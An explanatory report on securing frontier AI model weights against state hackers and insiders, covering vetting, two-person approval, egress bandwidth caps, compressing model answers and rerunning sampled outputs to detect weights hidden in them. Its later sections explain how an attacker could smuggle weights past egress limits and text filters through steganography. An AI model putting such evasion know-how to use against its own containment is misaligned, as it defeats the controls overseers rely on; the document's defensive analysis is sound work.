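The best-protected government networks also seem to be vulnerable. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a US official's statement that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. The NSA declined to comment. It isn't public whether the testers started outside those networks or gave the model access inside, which would have made the task much easier. But the claim is a reason not to assume that classified systems are safe just because the four well-documented thefts didn't reach them.

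Defenders have to find nearly every flaw to shut out a well-prepared state. Suppose a state holds 50 zero-days, and AI lets software makers find and fix 90% of all flaws, independently of which ones the state knows about. The state would have about five left, with only about a 0.5% chance of having lost all 50. If the makers found and fixed 99%, that chance would rise to about 60%. In practice a state needs flaws in the particular software that a lab uses, and often several that work together, so fixing only some flaws helps defenders more than it does in this example.

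Labs have a head start because they can use a new model on their own code for weeks or months before anyone outside has it. They also have the source code, which an intruder usually lacks. How much the head start helps depends on how good other tools are. More than 100 security specialists and executives told the US government in June 2026 that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They were arguing against restrictions on models they wanted to use, but many said they regularly worked with other models, including open ones, which foreign intelligence services can also get.

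Finding a flaw helps the defender only if someone fixes it. Anthropic could fix its own code at once, but after Cathedral's test it had to switch off the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs. Agencies with old systems are in a worse position, because AI will find flaws that nobody can fix without replacing the system. A lab's office network is in between, since it depends on many suppliers of varying quality, and AI probably helps intruders there for now. The servers that hold the weights are more promising for the defender, because a lab can keep the software on them small, change it rarely and have its best models check all of it. It could never do that with all the software its employees use.

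## Vetting staff and stopping insiders

Insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access, may not need a software flaw because they start out past the defences that remote hackers have to break. A state can recruit someone on the staff, threaten an employee's relative abroad or send its own person to apply for a job. Governments rely heavily on investigating people before trusting them, and Aschenbrenner counted this among the reasons why labs can't protect themselves alone. Companies have weaker powers to investigate staff, but people who had passed the government's vetting carried out two very large thefts of American secrets.

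### What agencies can ask of staff and labs can't

Americans who need to see classified material fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Department took over most of these investigations from OPM in 2019. For decades, agencies reinvestigated Top Secret holders about every five years. They are now replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers search year-round for new arrests or money troubles.

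The CIA, the NSA and a few other agencies also give polygraph tests, which record pulse, breathing and sweating during questioning. Scientists doubt that the tests detect lies reliably, though they may frighten some people into confessing. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and clearance holders promise to keep classified information secret for life. Keeping defence documents without permission carries up to ten years in prison, and passing them to a foreign government can carry a life sentence.

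A lab can check an applicant's identity, qualifications, references and criminal record, usually with the applicant's consent. It can also ask about outside jobs and investors and monitor what staff do on company computers, but it can't do much more. Since 1988, federal law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs. Employers generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship, and they may not reject people because of the country they come from.

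Even if the law allowed it, a citizens-only lab would lose many of its best researchers. Brundage thinks requiring a clearance for everyone at a frontier company isn't viable, because these companies depend on so many non-citizens. He argues that AI research needs conversation and open access more than maintaining a decades-old nuclear weapon does, so extreme measures could destroy the lead they are supposed to protect.

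Staff also often move between rival labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave still owe their old employer confidentiality, but they take their knowledge with them, and outsiders can rarely tell whether an idea is new or a former employer's secret. Agencies have an easier time here because an officer at the CIA, for example, has no domestic competitor to join.

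Stricter screening would help less than it seems, because spies are rare. Suppose five of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees were spies, and a test caught 80% of spies but wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. It would flag four spies and about 530 honest employees, and miss one spy. The company would then have to investigate hundreds of innocent people, some of whom would leave. It would also hold files on its employees' debts and affairs, much like those hackers took from OPM.

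### Two thefts by people with clearances

Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016, on assignments at the NSA and other agencies. At times he held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information, which only people approved for a particular subject may see. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (2019) contains his plea agreement, in which he admitted taking classified papers and files home since the late 1990s. The agreement lists twenty documents from the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the agency that runs US spy satellites. The newest dates from 17 August 2016, ten days before the FBI searched his house in Maryland.

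Martin may have stolen much less than the 50 terabytes often attributed to him. That figure comes from the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), in which U.S. prosecutors estimated that the seized computers, drives and discs held "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information". They had not yet worked out where all of it came from or how much was classified, and the plea agreement gives no total.

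By the prosecutors' account, the man hardly hid what he was doing. Many of the marked documents lay openly in his home office or in the back of his car, which he parked in the driveway. They found a letter on his devices, apparently written in 2007, in which he called his colleagues clowns and told them, "It's the bread and butter stuff that will trip you up." They also quoted the security training he had taken, which included the warning that among millions of people with security clearances "it takes just one person to undo it all".

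Martin pleaded guilty to keeping defence information, not to sharing it. He got nine years, one less than the maximum, and the US attorney called it one of the longest sentences ever in such a case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

The CIA lost its hacking tools in a similar way. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, began releasing papers about them under the name "Vault 7". The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It concludes that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the tools were on a separate software-development network, DevLAN, which did not record what its users did.

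The investigators also found that DevLAN's users shared administrator passwords, could read old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA had nevertheless certified the network, which met all the agency's requirements at the time. The agency had also missed warning signs about at least one person with access. It learned of the theft about a year after it happened, and only because WikiLeaks published the stolen material. If the thief had handed everything to a foreign state instead, the investigators wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". An AI lab without good logs could also lose its model weights without noticing.

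In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and unrelated crimes.

Clearances did not stop either theft. They may still keep other spies out, though nobody outside the government can count how many vetting has turned away or deterred from applying. But Martin kept his clearance through two decades of stealing, during which investigators would normally have re-examined him several times. Vetting is better at finding debts and foreign contacts than at finding an employee who takes classified material home.

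Monitoring the internet connection would not have helped much either. Martin's hoard was on drives, discs and paper. The heavily redacted public version of the CIA report doesn't explain how the files left the building, but DevLAN was separate from the CIA's main network, so a portable drive is the obvious guess. A cheap one typically copies 150 megabytes a second, so 180 gigabytes would take 20 minutes and 34 terabytes more than two and a half days.

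The investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the folder of finished tools, because it was several terabytes, which made it harder to export, and because the CIA had protected it better than the rest. A large model's weights also run to a few terabytes. They would fit on one portable drive, but copying them takes hours rather than minutes.

### The Google and OpenAI cases

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to hire him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models and moved them to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 announcement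 of his arrest. The pages contained know-how, not model weights. A check at hiring would presumably have found nothing, because he had not yet stolen anything.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the trade-secret convictions. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

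Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, the same as Martin's crime. So Aschenbrenner's claim that companies can't threaten leakers with prison is too strong, since the government can do it for them. One case is weak evidence of what other judges would do, but a researcher tempted by a large offer from abroad might well think it was worth risking a year in prison. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove the more serious charge when the buyer is a private company.

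The OpenAI case is still undecided. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device in the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September. It was wrapped in toilet paper, its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI determined that someone had plugged it in about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

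Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing secrets or working for a foreign government. They stress that he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia, that the Saudi government paid for his wife's and baby's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked those tickets. His lawyer replied that this person was the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. Prosecutors also allege contact with the Saudi royal family, according to the headline of CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

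In late November a judge released Alfozan from jail on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had written in a motion that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's account. A trial may settle whether he planted the device, but it may not show who he planted it for.

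Whoever planted the device, OpenAI found it within days, whereas the CIA took a year to learn of its loss. That reflects well on OpenAI's office security, though nobody knows how many such devices a company fails to find. From where it was placed, the device could pick up only conversation. According to the complaint, meetings in that room covered unpublished research and product plans, which restricting access to weights would not have protected.

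### Controls that don't depend on trusting one person

A lab can reduce the harm a disloyal employee does without knowing who the employee is. The main tool is two-person approval, which the US military has long used for nuclear weapons. For model weights it works roughly like this:

1. An engineer who needs the file asks for it, giving a reason and a length of time.
2. Another authorised person reviews the request. Nobody can approve their own.
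3. If the reviewer agrees, the system issues a login that works only for that task and soon expires.
4. The system records the request, the approval and everything the engineer then does, in a log that neither of them can edit.

Anthropic listed two-person approval for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Another control lets company computers run only approved programs, which makes it harder for an employee or an intruder to install software for copying the weights.

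Two-person approval works much better when the list of authorised people is short. In the table, each authorised person independently has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, a made-up figure that is probably too high.

| People authorised | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

The two-person rule cuts the danger by less than a third with 200 people, but more than twentyfold with ten. The real benefit is probably larger, because two disloyal colleagues would have to find each other and risk talking about it. But a state with one agent in place could help that agent trick or pressure the second person, and a reviewer who approves 30 requests a day will stop reading them.

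An engineer who can change an inference server's software without anyone else's approval can also get around the rule, because they don't need to ask for the file. Labs therefore have to require a second person to review changes to that code as well, and to count every program with standing access as a reader. Anthropic's list included tighter control of such changes, though the company did not describe in its announcement how strict the controls were.

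The same rule had mixed results at the NSA. After Edward Snowden, another contractor, leaked its files in 2013, the agency's director announced that system administrators would need a second person's approval to copy sensitive data. Martin's hoard included NSA papers from 2014. Either the rule did not cover what he was doing or the agency had not fully introduced it.

Data centres need searches too, because a technician standing next to a server can bypass network restrictions by removing a disk or plugging in a drive. Operators can search people on the way in and out, block unused ports, film the aisles and destroy old disks on site. In Brundage's sketch of a well-protected data centre, nobody gets near the chips unless several people know what that person is doing and watch them throughout. Such security is expensive but not new, and Google already uses metal detectors and cameras at its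 data centres. However, many of the technicians work for a lab's cloud partners, so the lab relies on those companies' hiring.

A lab should find all this easier than an agency does. Few of a lab's staff need the raw weights, so requiring a second person's approval would rarely interrupt them, whereas an agency that required it for every document could not get its work done. Most lab engineers also log in to data centres many miles away, while the thief at the CIA worked in the building where the data was. To get the weights onto a portable drive, the engineers would first have to send several terabytes to a laptop over a connection that the lab can monitor and slow.

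Keeping the access list short would also get around Brundage's objection to clearances. A lab that can't require clearances for thousands of researchers might manage it for the 20 or so people who handle the weights directly, if Congress or a government contract gave it the legal basis. Government checks would help because they cover foreign contacts and sudden money, which a company is least able to investigate. But relying on those checks alone, as Martin's employers in effect did, would be a mistake.

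But the CIA had advantages on paper too. DevLAN belonged to a small group of talented programmers under pressure to deliver, and the investigators blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". That group sounds more like a frontier lab than OPM does. Most of the missing safeguards were cheap and well known, but nobody with authority had made the group adopt them.

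In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that its controls mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers and that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In its August 2026 risk report, it still treated such insiders as out of scope, which would include an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

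## The size of model weights and limits on outgoing data

Anyone who gains access to a lab's model weights still has to get them out. A technician at the lab might smuggle out a drive, but a hacker working from abroad has to send the file through the lab's own network connections. The best-known argument that labs are easier to defend than agencies is that, if the file is big enough, a lab can limit its outgoing data so tightly that copying the weights would take weeks. How well this works depends mostly on how much text the lab has to send to its customers.

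### How large the weights are

Labs seldom disclose the size of their models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentioned "multi-terabyte model weights" but gave no figure. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, about as much as a good laptop holds. Sizes are easier to establish for open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and they take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. That is about four and a half bits per parameter. At eight bits per parameter, the file would be nearly twice as large.

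Outsiders can only roughly estimate the size of closed models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of which were very obscure. A model can't work out an obscure fact from other facts, so it has to store it, and a model with more parameters can store more facts. Li measured this relationship on 93 open models of known size and applied it to closed ones. Several closed models looked larger than any open one, but the true size could easily be a third of the estimate or three times as large.

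A reader's comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post by the Harvard researcher Rinberg, cites Elon Musk as saying that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 has 6 trillion. The reader estimated that the weights of leading models take up 1 to 10 terabytes. Rinberg largely agreed, though his own calculations use 1 terabyte. Four terabytes is a reasonable middle figure.

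### How long a copy takes

The sum is simple:

copying time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, since a byte is eight bits. At that speed, copying a 4-terabyte model out would take about 53 minutes. If the lab limited outgoing data to 1 terabyte a day, the same copy would take 4 days, and at 100 gigabytes a day it would take 40 days.

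| What the thief wants | Assumed size | 10 gigabits per second, no cap | Cap of 1 TB a day | Cap of 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a leading model | 4 TB | 53 minutes | 4 days | 40 days |
| OPM's background files, at 1 MB a person | 21.5 TB | 4.8 hours | 21.5 days | 215 days |
| OPM's background files, at 10 KB a person | 215 GB | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |
| The State Department's 60,000 emails, at 75 KB each | 4.5 GB | 4 seconds | 6 minutes | 65 minutes |
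| Microsoft's signing key | A few KB | Instant | Instant | Instant |

Research also finds that weights can be shrunk well below their normal size, so a lab should assume that an attacker could copy its model faster than estimated.

The emails and the key fit the usual claim that agencies lose small files and labs would lose a huge one. The OPM breach may not, since the background files would have been five times the size of the model if they averaged a megabyte per person. A compressed set of ten fingerprint images takes up somewhat under a megabyte, so if OPM stored images, the 5.6 million sets would have come to a few terabytes. The CIA's thief may have taken as much as 34 terabytes. Size alone is therefore an unreliable way to distinguish labs from agencies.

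A cap of 100 gigabytes a day would probably not have protected OPM, even if its files were at the large end, 21.5 terabytes. Copying them out would have taken seven months, and the second intruder was inside for more than eleven. The intruder would also have had useful files from the first hour.

### Why part of a model is worth little

A thief who copies half of OPM's background files has files on almost 11 million people. Half of a model is nearly useless, because a model calculates in stages, each using the result of the one before, and it needs all of them to answer any question.

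Interrupting a theft partway therefore prevents more harm at a lab than at an agency. Hackers who steal documents can take the best ones first, as the group in the State Department's email probably did, so a defender who cuts them off halfway may already have lost the most valuable material. A lab that stops a theft after 60% of its weights have left prevents nearly all of the harm. At OPM, stopping the theft at 60% would still have left the hackers with the files of 13 million people.

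A thief probably needs somewhat less than 100% of a model's weights to use it, since models tolerate a fair amount of damage and someone with nearly all the weights might be able to repair the model. There is little public evidence on how much less, so a lab that has lost 90% of a model can't assume it is safe. The thief could also steal the missing part later or from another site, since a released model usually stays the same for months.

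### Why a lab can predict its traffic

A limit on outgoing data is only useful if it can be low without stopping legitimate work. Agencies would struggle to set one, because their staff send reports, attachments and video at irregular times, and a sudden large transfer might be a response to an auditor's request. A lab usually bills its customers by the token, so it knows how much text each data centre should have sent. A site that sold 250 billion tokens in a day should have sent about a terabyte of answers. If 1.3 terabytes left, the lab should investigate the difference.

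This holds only for the servers that handle customer requests. A lab's office network carries the same unpredictable mix of traffic as an agency's, so a cap on outgoing data would be about as awkward there.

### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He wanted a data centre where attackers could not send the weights out over the network in a useful time, even if they controlled every inference server. The lab would then depend mainly on the device that enforces the limit. Engineers can check that device far more thoroughly than the server software because it does one simple job.

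Greenblatt suggested putting several independent counters on the outgoing cable, some of them built from unusual hardware so that one hidden back door couldn't compromise them all. The cable should also be too slow to carry the whole model quickly, in case every counter failed. To hinder a thief who collects a model piece by piece, he suggested regularly shuffling the order of its numbers, which can be done without changing its answers. Pieces copied on different days would then not fit together, and the thief would have to work out the new order each time or send much more data.

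The lowest workable cap depends on how much the lab has to send, and he listed ways to reduce that:

- The customer's question never has to leave again, and most of the text a model handles is text it reads. Rinberg estimated that about 20 colleagues in AI safety sent their models roughly 20 times as much data as came back.
- Rejected drafts and step-by-step reasoning that the customer doesn't need can stay inside.
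- A lab's researchers, who may use a model very heavily, can work on machines in the same building.
- The data centre can compress its answers before sending them.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that these measures would cheaply guarantee that attackers would need physical means to get the weights out. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He said that he is not a security expert and that much depended on figures only the labs have.

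In his more hopeful scenario, a top model might send out less data in its whole life than its weights take up. He reasoned that if a lab expected to run a model on far more text than it had trained on, it would usually do better to train a stronger model. Under the rule of thumb of the time, a model had about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text, so the number of tokens it generated would be similar to its number of parameters.

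For popular models this has not held. The reader who commented on Rinberg's post reported that OpenAI handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day through its developer service in October 2025. If a tenth of those were answers, it took OpenAI under four days to generate one token for every parameter of a 3-trillion-parameter model, though the tokens came from several models. Greenblatt also expected models to grow much faster than they seem to have. He guessed that GPT-6 would take up 100 terabytes, ten times the top of the reader's range. A model that size would be much easier to protect by limiting outgoing data.

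### A terabyte of answers a day

Rinberg says the main obstacle to capping outgoing data is that a lab can't set the cap below what it has to send to customers. He estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day. If a model's weights were also about 1 terabyte, a cap that let all that text through would delay a thief by about one day.

That estimate is rough. He started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He assumed 2 bytes per token, counted half of the tokens as answers and multiplied by four to scale up to OpenAI. But he put a trillion tokens at 500 gigabytes, when at 2 bytes each they come to 2 terabytes. With that corrected, his method gives about 4 terabytes a day. He also thought that fewer than half of the tokens were answers, and if the true share is a tenth, the figure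 falls to 0.8 terabytes. So 1 terabyte is still plausible, though partly by luck.

The reader started from the roughly one quadrillion tokens a month that Google was processing in July 2025. That gave about 7 terabytes of answers a day, or 700 gigabytes at each of ten data centres. Allowing for eight months of growth, the reader estimated 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day, the same range as the size of the weights.

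If both ranges are right, copying out the weights under a cap set at the level of customer traffic would take between a few hours and ten days. Serving pictures, audio and video shortens that time because it raises customer traffic, and so the cap. A one-megabyte picture is as large as 250,000 tokens of text, so a lab should keep the servers that send these files separate from those that hold its best language model.

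### Compressing the answers

Everyday compression programs shrink text to about a third of its size. A language model can do much better, because it is good at guessing the next word. In Greenblatt's design, the lab has an inner data centre with the weights and an outer one that deals with customers. Both hold a copy of the same weaker model, which the lab can afford to lose. An answer travels like this:

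1. The outer data centre receives a question, gives it a number and passes it in.
2. The strong model in the inner data centre writes the answer.
3. The weaker model goes through the answer and, at each token, predicts what comes next. If it expected the actual token, the inner data centre sends a very short code, and if the token surprised it, a longer one.
4. The outer data centre runs the same weaker model, which makes the same predictions, so it can turn the codes back into the exact answer and send it to the customer.

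When compressed, a token to which the weaker model assigned probability *p* takes up about −log₂(*p*) bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand. Without compression, a typical English token takes up about 32 bits.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the method on two large collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. Mistral-7B, a small open model, reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Versions of Mistral tuned to particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, reduced it to 9%. A real system would have to choose a version before it had the answer, and choosing from the question alone still reduced the text to 10%. Lossless compression therefore shrinks text by a factor of roughly five to ten.

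A terabyte of daily answers would then need only 100 to 200 gigabytes of outgoing data, and the 4-terabyte model would take 20 to 40 days to copy instead of four. The lab needs extra computing at both ends to do this. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic, which suggests the company is interested, though the paper doesn't show that Anthropic compresses its customers' answers this way.

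The savings fall well short of the hundredfold reduction, to about 0.1 bits per token, that Greenblatt thought plausible. His colleague Fabien Roger got below 1 bit in a small experiment, after which Greenblatt doubted that larger models alone would reach 0.1. Roger's set-up was also easy because he had trained the small model to imitate the large one, and the large one always picked its most likely word.

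A lab could reduce its outgoing data further if the customer didn't need the exact text. On mathematics and coding problems, Rinberg and colleagues asked the strong model to restate its answer as briefly as possible, which brought the data down to about 3%. They also tried a version of Twenty Questions, in which a small model attempts a problem and the strong model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt, so only ten bits have to leave the lab. Of the problems that the small model had failed but a stronger model could solve, the small model then solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

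Those figures overstate how well the method works. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain there came from the model checking its own work. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for use. Customers who pay for the best model would also notice if a weaker one had written most of what they received. For now, a lab can count on little more than the factor of five to ten.

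### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A fast theft, like the 53-minute copy, is over before anyone can react. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so people have time to notice and stop it. A slow theft takes so long that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the time the copy is complete. An egress limit turns a fast theft into an intermediate one. The lab's security staff then have to stop the theft, or at least hinder the thief enough to make it slow.

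If staff have a 10% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs 53 minutes will almost certainly finish. One who needs 4 days finishes unnoticed about 66% of the time, and one who needs 40 days only about 1.5% of the time. If the daily chance of detection is 2%, those last two figures rise to 92% and 45%. A cap on outgoing data therefore does little without good monitoring, which in turn needs the cap to slow the theft enough for staff to notice it.

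Staff at the breached agencies would mostly have been too slow. The State Department's team took about a month to notice the theft of its email, which would have been in time under a 100-gigabyte cap but far too late under a 1-terabyte one. OPM and the SolarWinds victims took most of a year. Labs have had mixed results. In April 2026, contractors breached Anthropic's security and reached Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is. But the model had been reachable for about two weeks by then. Terabytes of unbilled traffic should be easier to spot than a misused login.

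A thief can't quietly use the whole allowance, because customers are using most of it. Another reader of Rinberg's post asked whether someone wouldn't notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. If a site's cap is 1 terabyte and its customers take 700 gigabytes on an average day, a thief who sticks to the spare 300 gigabytes needs about 13 days for a 4-terabyte model. Going faster means crowding out real answers, and customers complain. (Whether a thief could hide the weights inside real answers is a separate problem.)

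The limit has to apply to the total data leaving a site, because an intruder who controls thousands of servers could have each one send a small part of the weights without any single machine looking unusual.

### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and security software can block unusual flows. Anthropic said it expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. It also reported that, to set the limits, its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect intruders.

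By February 2026, Anthropic listed the controls first among ten notable protections for its weights. It said they made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which would be true of almost any cap and is a weaker claim than its aim the year before. Another protection on the list stops anyone from saving the weights to cloud storage outside the company's control. This complements the cap, which would do little if a copy could leave by another route.

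According to rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report still listed egress limits. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten protections without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness. The company also doesn't appear to have published the cap. Keeping it from attackers is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't use Anthropic's own figures in the copying-time formula.

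Anthropic's next step seems to be isolating some of its computing environments from outside networks. In an update to its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026, it said it had built prototypes, mostly to find out how much they would slow its staff. It had not built matching physical security for them. It plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The roadmap doesn't mention egress limits, but an environment with few outgoing connections would be a natural place for a tight one.

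### The models that are easiest to protect

A tight cap on outgoing data works best for a model that has no customers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks whose outgoing connections have a speed limit built into the hardware. The limit should make theft infeasible even if nobody detects the attempt. The draft notes that this assumes models much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and it calls for other controls where that isn't so. Its main case is a lab that uses its best model to automate its own research, so the design has no connection to the outside world and avoids the problem of customer traffic.

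Such a lab might have to send out little data. From a rough survey, Rinberg estimated that about 20 colleagues together received 5 gigabytes of model output a week, or about 36 megabytes per person per day. At that rate, all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would need about 190 gigabytes a day. Under a cap at that level, sending out a 4-terabyte model would take three weeks, or about seven months if the lab also compressed the output tenfold and lowered the cap to match. Automated agents would increase the traffic, but much of what they write can stay inside the enclave.

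This helps protect models such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, which may be the ones a state most wants. But research becomes harder, because the draft standard allows no network link between two enclaves, so labs have to use encrypted drives to move anything too big for the cap. Labs that train one model across several sites might find that unworkable.

### What a cap can't stop

Network limits can't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive, so Greenblatt, like Brundage, also wanted close physical control of everyone in the data centre. He still considered it a big win if thieves had to come in person. That seems right, since the hackers in all four well-documented agency breaches worked remotely. However, the strictest limits create a new physical risk, because the lab itself then has to carry weights between sites.

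Limits on outgoing data are less effective when several sites leak at once. Suppose a lab serves a 4-terabyte model from ten data centres, each with a cap of 1 terabyte a day. A thief with access to one data centre needs four days to copy the model, but a thief with access to all ten needs less than ten hours. If compressing legitimate traffic tenfold allowed caps ten times lower, these times would rise to 40 days and four days. Breaking into ten sites is more work than breaking into one, though perhaps not much more if they all run the same software. Claude runs in competing companies' data centres, so somebody would have to notice small excesses at each of them and add them up within hours. Anthropic expects the problem to grow. According to rud.is, its August report warned that new computing capacity was arriving from providers whose security varies.

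An intruder can also use the model on the lab's own servers without copying it. Greenblatt thought this was considerably less bad than losing the weights.

A cap on outgoing data does not protect small secrets. Many companies adapt a model to their own needs with an add-on file, often around 100 megabytes. If a cap made the main weights take 40 days to steal, a thief could still copy out one of these files in about a minute and a half, and decryption keys in a few thousandths of a second. A thief may not need the network to steal algorithmic insights, which can be read off a screen, as RAND notes. A lab has to guard small secrets much as an agency guards its documents, by limiting who can read them.

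## Checking the answers a model sends out

An egress limit has to let customers' answers through, so a hacker who has taken over an inference server could try to hide pieces of the weights inside them. The traffic would look ordinary, with the right number of tokens going to paying customers. Hiding a message inside something innocent is called steganography, and it works in an agency's email too. But a lab can check an answer by rerunning the program that wrote it, which an email server can't do.

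### Why reading the answers isn't enough

The simplest defence is to look for strange text. A filter can flag long strings of digits, and a language model can flag sentences to which it assigns a very low probability. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider both filters cheap and useful but point out that a capable attacker can get past them with text that reads naturally. Most things can be phrased in several reasonable ways, and the choice between them can carry a little information.

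Better filters won't catch every hidden message. In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved that, if ordinary cryptography works, someone can hide messages so well that any practical test flags them hardly more often than it flags innocent text. Their hiding method is slow, but the result is still discouraging for a defender who knows only what normal messages look like. A lab knows more, because it can work out exactly which message its model should have sent.

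### Rerunning the answer

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. The software then picks one with some randomness, so that answers vary. In a common method it adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

The temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of each token. The computer calculates the random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same random numbers. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can therefore work out which token should have come next.

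Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", and the model scores "mat" at 2.0, "rug" at 1.5 and "floor" at 1.0. With a temperature of 1, the seed adds 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 1.3, so the next word should be "rug". If the customer received "floor", something went wrong, even though "floor" is a sensible word that no filter would flag.

The check that Rinberg and colleagues propose works like this:

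1. A machine outside the inference server records every question, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter afterwards.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of these records.
3. It runs the question and the answer through a clean copy of the model and calculates which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It compares these tokens with the ones that went out, and security staff investigate if the differences are too large or too frequent.

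The third step takes less compute than writing the answer did. A model writes one token at a time, but the trusted server already has the whole text and can process every position at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster. Using the existing text also keeps the comparison aligned. If the trusted server wrote its own answer instead, a single different word would change what it wrote next, and everything after that word would fail to match.

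The lab needs to check only a small share of its answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A lab that sends out a billion answers a day would check about one in 80,000 to get the larger sample. The sample has to be unpredictable, because a thief who knew which answers the lab would check could hide data in the others.

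### Why honest reruns sometimes differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 plus 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100.8 would round to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they do an enormous number of additions, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server is handling.

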